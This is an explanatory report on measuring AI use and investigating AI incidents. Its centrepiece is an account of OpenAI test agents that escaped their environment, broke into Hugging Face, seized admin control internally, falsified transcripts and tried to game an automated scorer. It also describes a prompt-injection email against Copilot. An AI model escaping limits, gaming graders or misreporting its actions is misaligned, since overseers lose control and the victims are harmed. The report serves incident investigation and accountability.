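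These investigations also showed that counts of flagged conversations can be unreliable. Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players describing how well their characters fought. The filters flagged only 60 percent of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

### Outside researchers and Clio

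Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only grouped results. Anthropic could review these for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding for being embarrassing. It altered or removed less than 5 percent of the groups in each study.

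The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. An insurer would probably find this more useful than a list of subjects. But Clio's 94 percent accuracy was for sorting conversations by subject, so that figure does not show how well Claude judges whether work is consequential.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong with all of them, and it tends to assume the worst. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends fixed categories that include an option such as "nothing notable". It removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions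 because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading.

### What OpenAI publishes

Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and had models classify one message from each. They found that daily messages grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, while the share unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly, and anyone can download its *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice has become the largest category, with 28.1 percent of requests.

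The 2025 sample left out users who gave their age as under 18, users who were not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These omissions matter for safety because teenagers may be especially vulnerable, people may delete the conversations that trouble them most, and OpenAI presumably banned many of the accounts for misuse. The sample is reasonable for studying how adults use ChatGPT, but it could badly understate some harms.

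Figures from different companies are also hard to combine. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of the ChatGPT messages, compared with 33 percent of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. Much of the gap is probably real, since Claude is popular with programmers. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude's website and app in February 2026. But the studies also counted different things. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. All three companies started from the same US government list of work tasks but sorted conversations at different levels of detail.

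OpenAI and Anthropic leave business accounts out of these studies. OpenAI also leaves out its coding agent, Codex, and says its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use as a result. An insurer that covers businesses would most want data on this use.

### Counting agent tools from public data

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies agent use without any company's private records. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of the tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An automated classifier sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or take an action, such as editing a file or sending an email.

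Download figures were available for 42,498 of the tools. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of downloads. Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions and tracked them in a trial project with the UK's financial authorities.

Tracking downloads of published tools for AI agents can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Downloads work less well as a denominator for incident rates, because Stein could not see whether agents used the downloaded tools. One company might download a payment tool once and use it a million times, while another downloads it every day for automatic tests and never makes a payment.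 The data also exclude tools that companies build for their own private use.

### How a denominator helps with attribution

Usage figures can also help to show whether AI caused a harm at all. Imagine that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that each year 10 in every 100,000 people go into hospital with a certain mental illness. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the expected number of users admitted in a year is

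100,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000.

If half the users open the chatbot on any given day, about 5,000 of these patients will have used it the day before they went into hospital. That is more than 13 a day, so newspapers could report alarming cases daily even if the chatbot were harmless.

Now suppose hospitals find 12,500 admissions among users. Chance would normally move the total by only about √10,000 = 100, so luck cannot explain the extra 2,500. But age might:

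| | Admissions per 100,000 people | Share of population | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20 | one third | one half |
| 30 and over | 5 | two thirds | one half |
| Average rate per 100,000 | | 10 | 12.5 |

Because the users are younger than the population, we would expect 12,500, and the apparent effect disappears. Real users are young too. Chatterji and colleagues found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

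Researchers should compare users with non-users of the same age, and heavy users with light ones. If heavy users are admitted to hospital more often, the chatbot may be harming them, or the illness may be causing the heavy use, since someone who cannot sleep has more hours to chat. Records of when patients used the chatbot help distinguish the two by showing whether use increased before or after the first symptoms. Loneliness could still cause both the illness and the heavy use.

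Model updates offer a better test because they reach everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about a week. With 12,500 admissions a year, about 240 would occur in an ordinary week, give or take 15. An update that raised the risk by 20% would add 48 admissions that week, which a researcher would probably notice. A 5% increase would add only 12, too few to distinguish from normal variation, but would put hundreds of extra people in hospital if it lasted all year.

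If there were 15,000 admissions in a year when comparable people would have had 12,500, the best estimate would be that the chatbot had contributed to about one in six of them. An investigator would need the records of individual conversations to identify which ones.

No single organisation holds all the data for this calculation. The provider records how much each person used the chatbot and when, and often the age they gave. Hospitals, insurers and death registries record the outcomes. Researchers must either link the two sets of records or recruit several hundred patients and a similar group of people without the illness, and ask them all to share their chat histories. The second approach does not need the provider's help, but it misses deleted chats and people who refuse.

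### Published safety rates

OpenAI has published some of the most useful figures on mental health. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The rate for psychosis or mania is lower when counted by message instead of by user. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the signs appeared in only 0.01 percent of messages.

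OpenAI deserves credit for giving rates as well as examples, but rates this low are very sensitive to error. Wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, which is most of the 560,000 counted. OpenAI's classifiers could also miss many people who are ill but hide it. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI's report, acknowledges that events this rare are hard to measure.

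OpenAI also points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some of it will appear in any large group of users. Finding out whether ChatGPT adds to the distress would require comparing its users with similar people who do not use it. The totals also grow with the number of users. TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI put weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the rate stayed at 0.07 percent, 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

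### What outsiders can check

AI companies publish usage data, but "there is no independent source to corroborate it," according to the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, quoted by Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) also criticise companies for releasing only summary statistics, which outsiders cannot re-analyse. Companies can also leave out whole subjects, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports do not mention erotic content.

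Researchers have responded by collecting conversations themselves. Reuel's AI Observatory combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier collections, all with users' consent. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 chats that people had chosen to make public. These collections can show uses that companies don't mention, but people who publish or donate their chats may not be typical users.

The largest collection is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the US agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations. Its published figures cover 65,689 adults. If all of them were active in a given week, then at OpenAI's rates about 46 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 99 would show signs of suicidal planning. Those numbers are large enough for a rough independent check of OpenAI's rates, though people in a crisis may be less likely to join such a panel.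 The panel is far too small to study hospital admissions, because a rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean only about seven admissions a year.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to any further use of these conversations. They have some reason for distrust. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) examined 42 chatbot websites and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine leaked users' exact words. These leaks came from ordinary web-tracking software, not from research, but users can't easily tell which companies are careful.

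Totals work well for studying common uses, and a count of tool calls or hours reveals much less than the text of a conversation. Descriptions of groups are riskier. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of Anthropic's pilot and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65 percent of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio, and argue that such systems need formal mathematical guarantees of privacy. Larger groups would protect users better but hide more of the rare events that matter for safety.

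A provider can also delete the text quickly and keep only the counts, but then it must know in advance what to count. If doctors discovered a new kind of harm in 2028, a provider that had kept only totals by subject could not search its 2027 conversations for it. Keeping a small random sample of conversations for longer, under strict controls, would be a sensible compromise.

The most promising approach for health research is to analyze the data inside a secure system that releases only approved results. Chatterji and colleagues used such a system, called a "clean room", to match ChatGPT users to employment data and compare ChatGPT use across occupations. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, researchers could run only queries approved in advance and get results only for groups of at least 100 users. A similar system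 could match chatbot use to hospital records. Health data would need stricter rules and probably each patient's consent, but OpenAI has shown that the basic method works.

Anthropic says its pilot of this kind of access was slow and took a lot of staff time, partly because employees reviewed every group before releasing it. The researchers also had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users, who ask for different things. The pilot is a good start, but it has included only three studies so far, all by researchers Anthropic chose, and it does not yet give outsiders a general right to check a company's figures.

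### Use that nobody counts

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their inputs or outputs. These contracts protect trade secrets and patients' records, and leave less for a thief to steal. Clio excludes these customers even from its safety investigations. The provider still tracks how many tokens they use so it can bill them, but it cannot later find out what the tokens were for.

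Leaving out business use can distort an incident rate. Suppose agents work 20 million hours a year and cause 100 known incidents, and half of those hours are for businesses that the published figures omit. The true rate is 5 incidents per million hours, but dividing all 100 incidents by the 10 million published hours gives 10. To avoid this, a provider could classify each request while handling it and keep only a running total, if the contract allowed. An insurer could also ask its clients, since they know what they use agents for and receive the bills.

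When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer doesn't receive their text or have billing records of their use. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover every company between the developer and the user. They also cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration of a computer worm that ran on publicly available local models and changed its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model would have no record that the worm was using it.

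A model's download count gives only a rough idea of how much people use it, because one copy may answer a million questions and another none. Stein's method covers slightly more, since it counts downloads of a public tool regardless of which model the agent runs on. If a business runs its own model, the best usage records are on its own computers, and an insurer or regulator will have to ask for them.

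## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: how it was traced to OpenAI's agents

Usage records can show how many agents a company runs, but not which of them entered a particular computer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intruder's actions, and OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' work. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI had not noticed the break-in until the two companies compared evidence a week after the intrusion ended.

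### From intrusion to identification

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents enter parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private data, including four private code repositories |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
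| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a victim can learn a lot about an intrusion on its own. The company's log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines and reconstructed the timeline in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

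The log showed that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model they ran on. Hugging Face thought it could be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a possible victim.

The July 19 alert came from a separate episode, in which agents were interfering with OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had done nothing more after July 13, that alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about its agents' role in the intrusion.

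OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of security test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, preserved its storage and fixed the flaw. The tests resumed on July 7.

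OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had already seen the activity in June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### The evidence that matched

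OpenAI and Hugging Face found three matching identifiers, values that appeared in both companies' records and showed that the records concerned the same event.

The first was a set of Hugging Face credentials, the secret values that let a user or program into a system. OpenAI's staff found them on July 20 among files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also reported finding, in its investigation, the same storage account and the host name of an OpenAI server, which identifies the machine on a network.

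The credentials alone were fairly weak evidence. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, where other intruders could have found them too. An invented example shows why the other matches mattered. Suppose that 500 other groups could have carried out the intrusion, each as likely to be responsible as OpenAI's agents. If one in ten of them held the same credentials, 50 remain, and OpenAI's agents are one suspect among 51. If one in 100 of those had also used the same outside account, an average of 0.5 remain, and the chance that OpenAI's agents did it is

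1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67 percent.

If only one in 1,000 of those would also have left an OpenAI host name in Hugging Face's evidence, the chance rises above 99.9 percent.

This calculation assumes the matches were independent, but they were not entirely so. Some files in the outside account were public, so a stranger who found the account might have copied credentials from it, though that would not explain the host name as easily.

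### If either company had lacked its records

OpenAI's staff preserved the outside account's files before removing them. If they had deleted the files without preserving them, they would have had no Hugging Face credentials to ask about on July 20. They would have needed another reason to search the agents' transcripts for signs of the intrusion.

Hugging Face's records were just as easy to lose. After an intrusion, the safest course is often to replace every credential at once, and Hugging Face began a wider replacement as a precaution. If it had not kept a list of the credentials the intruder had taken, it could not have confirmed the match. From the match alone, without the host name and the outside account, OpenAI would have known that its agents held Hugging Face credentials but would have had to work out from its own transcripts what they did with them.

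Hugging Face could not easily have traced the intrusion alone either. The host name was somewhere in its evidence, but on July 16 the company did not know which model was responsible. Its investigators may not have found or recognised the name by then. An insurer that paid for Hugging Face's losses then would have had nobody to recover the money from.

The intrusion would have been much harder to trace if the intruder had run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face thought possible. No AI company would have had a second set of records, and the 17,000 events might have been the only evidence.

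### What METR and Redwood Research had

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

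The invited researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down before acting. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. Most entries were fragments of files, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. When CSIS published its account, OpenAI had not agreed to give Hugging Face a full log, so the researchers had better records than Hugging Face did.

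OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. For most of it, the researchers had about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the messages. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts, and the full set of messages arrived late on the last day. OpenAI later estimated that these first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

The researchers returned on August 5 and 6, and again on August 15 and 16, when they received nearly 1,200 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a simple search. They learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and that a word they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. If they had based their report on the first visit alone, they would have missed the falsification and probably misread some of the messages.

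### What was missing or unreliable

The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated times from moments when an agent had checked a clock or received a dated reply. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and trying to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of errors were under five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so the typical error elsewhere is probably larger. An error of a minute hardly affects a timeline of the whole intrusion, but it can make it impossible to tell which of two agents acted first.

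The transcripts were also missing some activity. To estimate how much, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for their origin. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to an agent but not to an action. The researchers concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board, but that the transcripts recorded only slightly more than 90 percent of it because many were incomplete. With only 100 messages sampled, these agents' share could be as low as about 95 percent. The check covers July 7 to 13, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before July 6.

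Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, so that the recorded action or result differed from the real one. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were still visible. The agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. The researchers found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people, but they could not rule out subtler falsification that they had missed.

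OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may be referring to different logs or to agents in training, but it does not explain the discrepancy.

The researchers also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody could repeat the test under slightly different conditions to see what changed the agents' behaviour.

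The researchers had little choice but to rely heavily on AI to read the evidence. Even at only a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to about a billion words, and many transcripts contained several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read a billion words.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, for their analysis. It produced well over 1,000 pages and made errors that they did not notice for some time. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers saw no sign that it lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using an uninvolved model for part of the work would have been a useful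 check.

### Whose agents acted, and why

The evidence established that the agents were OpenAI's. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion, roughly 95 percent running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the models and was running the agents itself, so there was no separate deployer or customer to share the responsibility. Responsibility would have been harder to assign if a customer had been running the agents.

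The agents' reasons are less certain. Early accounts said they were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and about 30 as mainly looking for answers or other agents' attempts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives often overlapped. Still, Hugging Face could not have learned the agents' motives from its own log, which showed what they took but not why.

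The transcripts also helped to explain why the agents were trying to cheat at all. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to use the board, and harder tasks probably took longer, so impossibility may not account for the whole difference.

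An agent's written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of why it acted. Many agents noted that entering Hugging Face was outside their task and then did it anyway. Their reasoning does not show why noting this so rarely stopped them.

Answering that would require studying how OpenAI trained the models, which was outside the researchers' scope. OpenAI's explanation is that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after cheating or using access they were not supposed to have, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. This fits what happened in July, but the model was presumably also becoming more capable during that run, which could explain part of the increase. A better test would be to train a similar model without the flawed tasks and compare the two. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication,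 and checking it was not part of their assignment.

The size of the harm also remains unclear. Both companies describe what the agents reached, but neither report gives a cost.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering events from June 26 to July 13. This scope excluded the agents' first improvised message boards in May, the interference with OpenAI's own systems on July 19, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the rest.

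The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that the review would be brief and would not look for root causes, as METR had stressed. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, objected that everyone known to have examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the expertise to investigate serious AI incidents and the power to demand documents and testimony.

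The researchers were much more positive about their access. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, said the company's staff were forthcoming and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data when they explained what was missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Platformer, a technology newsletter, added that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

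Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI shared data generously but kept control of the questions and the published text. The researchers also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have had less reason to worry about this.

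METR had published its own outline of a thorough investigation on July 28, the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR thought necessary, which went well beyond what the researchers received:

| Access on METR's list | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
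| Complete transcripts, or environments for recreating the incident | Transcripts covering slightly more than 90 percent of message board activity from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to test their effect, for an even deeper study | None, for the same reason |

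METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. That is a good reason to start with seven questions, but it does not justify limiting the investigation to them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have since sent OpenAI's chief executive separate letters asking for more information, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley asked 16 questions about the incident and OpenAI's response, and set a deadline of October 1. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony on September 30.

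Written answers cannot replace experiments on the main model. OpenAI says it has moved the model's files to restricted storage, so an investigator could still run the model if OpenAI agreed or the law required OpenAI to give access.

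## Records that must exist before an incident for its cause to be found

OpenAI and Hugging Face could trace the July 2026 intrusion because each had kept evidence that happened to match the other's. Investigators need nine kinds of record to avoid depending on such luck. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before every task.

| Question | Record | Who holds it | How long it should last | What nobody can establish without it |
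|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent and account identifiers | Deployer; the service the agent used | Several years | Whether an agent or a person acted, and which one |
| Who acted? | Affected parties' logs | Victim, bank or website | At least a year | What the agent's requests actually did |
| Who acted, and why? | Synchronised times | Everyone who keeps a log | As long as the log | Which event came first |
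| Why? | Full inputs and outputs | Deployer or provider | Six months to two years | Whether an attacker or a misleading document caused the error |
| Why? | Tool calls and replies | Deployer; the tool's operator | Six months to two years | Whether the model or the tool made the error |
| Why? | System prompt and software versions | The agent's developer | Several years | Whether a change in instructions or code caused the error |
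| Why? | The preserved model | Provider | At least as long as the full inputs | How often the model makes the error |
| Why? | Training records | Provider | As long as the model or its successors are in use | How the model came to make the error |
| How much harm? | Baseline amounts of use and error | Deployer and provider | Several years | How much harm would have happened anyway |

The periods are judgements, since no law sets most of them. They depend mainly on how long an incident can go unnoticed. OpenAI keeps the data of businesses that connect to its models for 30 days by default, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company's blog post. By comparison, the reporting delay for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database averaged 170 days. If other AI incidents took as long on average, and each was equally likely to come to light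 on any day, the share still unknown after 30 days would be

e^(−30/170) ≈ 84 percent.

About 34 percent would still be unknown after six months and about 1 percent after two years. Companies usually notice their own losses before newspapers report them, so the true shares are probably lower. Even so, 30 days looks too short for anything but the most obvious incidents.

### Agent identifiers

Two of the main ideas behind the list, activity logs and agent identifiers, come from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Identifiers show a bank or website that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. The two are much more useful together. A deployer can generally see everything its agent puts out, while a bank sees only the requests that reach it. If the bank stores the agent's identifier with each payment, it can later ask the deployer for the matching part of the log.

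An agent that logs in to a bank's systems with an employee's password leaves the same trace as the employee would. Amazon Web Services (2026) advises customers to list all the non-human identities that each AI system creates and to name a person responsible for each. In the opinion article *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, argues that security teams can say what an agent is allowed to do but may not be able to prove what it did.

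Each agent needs its own identifier, rather than one shared across a company, because an agent can start other agents to do parts of its task. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had done this. If all the agents in the July intrusion had carried the same identifier, Hugging Face would have learned whose they were but not which one took which file. Each identifier should also record which other agent, if any, started the agent that carries it.

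Identifiers do little against criminals, who can leave them off or copy someone else's. A digital signature would make copying harder, but nobody can force a fraudster with an open-weight model to use one. Identifiers are more useful for investigating accidents, although an agent that has escaped from a test may be sending requests by a route that doesn't attach one. Investigators would then need evidence left by chance, such as credentials and host names.

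Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption, because they wanted more study of the effects on privacy and the concentration of power. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, has since recommended that lawmakers require more reliable agent attribution.

### Classes of cause and the evidence for each

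An identifier can lead investigators to the right agent, but they still have to find out why it failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the conditions and management decisions behind it. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three classes:

| Class of cause | Example | Most useful records |
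|---|---|---|
| System factors, which are the same in every use | Flawed training data or a bad system prompt | System prompts, change logs, technical documentation |
| Contextual factors, which belong to one task or setting | A web page with hidden instructions, or a tool that is out of service | User's instructions, outside information, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive errors, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly | Overlooking a line in a document | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

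"Cognitive" here only describes the agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

One incident often has causes in all three classes. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The email was a contextual factor, and the failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have told them apart and obeyed the attacker anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to diagnose the problem properly. They would also need the history of Microsoft's defences to judge whether its fix was adequate.

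Some of the necessary facts are not in the agent's log. If an agent uses a web browser, the log may consist of screenshots, which do not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Training records are necessary for identifying some system factors, but they may not be enough to establish the cause. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had its own training records and still could not identify the cause with confidence. Its best explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had done harm in combination.

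### Wrong payments at three firms

An invented case shows what each record contributes. A wholesaler, a builder and a clinic all use AI agents to pay their suppliers. A different software company built each agent, but all three agents run on the same model. The model's provider releases a new version at 2 p.m. on a Monday. By Friday, the wholesaler's agent has sent 14 payments to the wrong accounts, the builder's has sent nine, and the clinic's has sent one.

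With all nine records, investigators find two unrelated causes. Some of the wholesaler's and the builder's suppliers had changed banks, and their invoices showed both the old and new account numbers. The new version of the model picks the old number more often than the previous version did. The clinic's agent received a forged invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay an attacker. The wholesaler and the builder may have a claim against the provider, while the clinic has to rely on its fraud insurance.

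Suppose eight of the nine records are intact, but the clinic's agent has no identifier of its own and uses the bookkeeper's account. The bank's records would then name the bookkeeper, and the only evidence that an agent sent the payment would be the clinic's own log, which an insurer may not want to rely on.

Without synchronised times, the provider could escape blame. The wholesaler sent its first wrong payment at 2:08 p.m., but if its clock runs 20 minutes slow, the payment is logged at 1:48, before the new version was released.

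Losing the full inputs has the opposite effect, because the hidden sentence is lost with them. All 24 errors then seem to come from the new version, and the provider is also blamed for the clinic's loss.

If a log omits the tool calls, it might contain only the agent's closing message that it had paid an invoice. If the money went to the wrong account, investigators could not tell whether the model chose that account or the payment program garbled the right one.

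Without a history of system prompts and software, investigators cannot rule out another possible cause. The wholesaler's software company might have told the agent that week to prefer account numbers already on file, which would produce exactly the same errors.

If the provider has deleted the previous version of the model, investigators know that the errors began after the update but can't tell whether the update caused them. The suppliers changed banks at about the same time, and the previous version might have handled the new invoices just as badly.

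Without training records, investigators can show that a new version of an AI model makes a payment mistake, but not how it learned to make it. The records might show that the provider rewarded the model for matching a company's past payments. Investigators would then know to check whether it also prefers old delivery addresses and old prices.

The banks' logs show which payments went through. If the builder's bank blocked three of the nine payments, the builder lost money on only six, but its agent's log might show nine completed requests.

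Finally, there must be a record of how much the system was used, because 14 errors alone don't show whether the update did any harm. Suppose the previous version made errors on two in every 1,000 invoices with two account numbers. In a week with 500 such invoices, it would have made about one error. But if the wholesaler had just bought a competitor and handled 7,000 of them that week, the previous version would also have made about 14.

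### Why one rerun is not enough

Investigators can test a suspected cause by giving the preserved model the same inputs again and then changing one thing at a time. The difficulty is that models choose their words partly at random. If the new version gets a certain kind of invoice wrong in 2.8 percent of attempts, a single rerun has a 97.2 percent chance of looking fine. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, investigators need

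ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.972) ≈ 106 reruns.

They need more to compare two versions. In 100 reruns of each, they might see three errors from the new version and none from the old. That could easily be luck, because if the versions were equally bad, three errors would all fall on the new one in one case out of eight. With 1,000 reruns of each combination, the results might be:

| Invoice | Wrong payments, previous version | Wrong payments, new version |
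|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's, as received | 2 | 28 |
| Clinic's, as received | 400 | 410 |
| Clinic's, with the hidden sentence removed | 0 | 0 |

The update clearly matters for the wholesaler's invoices. For the clinic's it makes no visible difference, since a gap of ten between 400 and 410 is well within chance, but removing the hidden sentence eliminates the error. The reruns also help with the size of the harm. At 28 errors per 1,000, the new version should get about 14 of the wholesaler's 500 invoices wrong, compared with one for the previous version. If the average wrong payment is $30,000, the update added about

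13 × $30,000 = $390,000.

These comparisons work only if everything else stays the same. Ezell and colleagues list the exact model version, the software around it and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Investigators also need the tools' recorded replies, because a website or an account balance will have changed since the incident. They can feed those replies back to the agent until it acts differently from the first time and makes a request that has no recorded reply.

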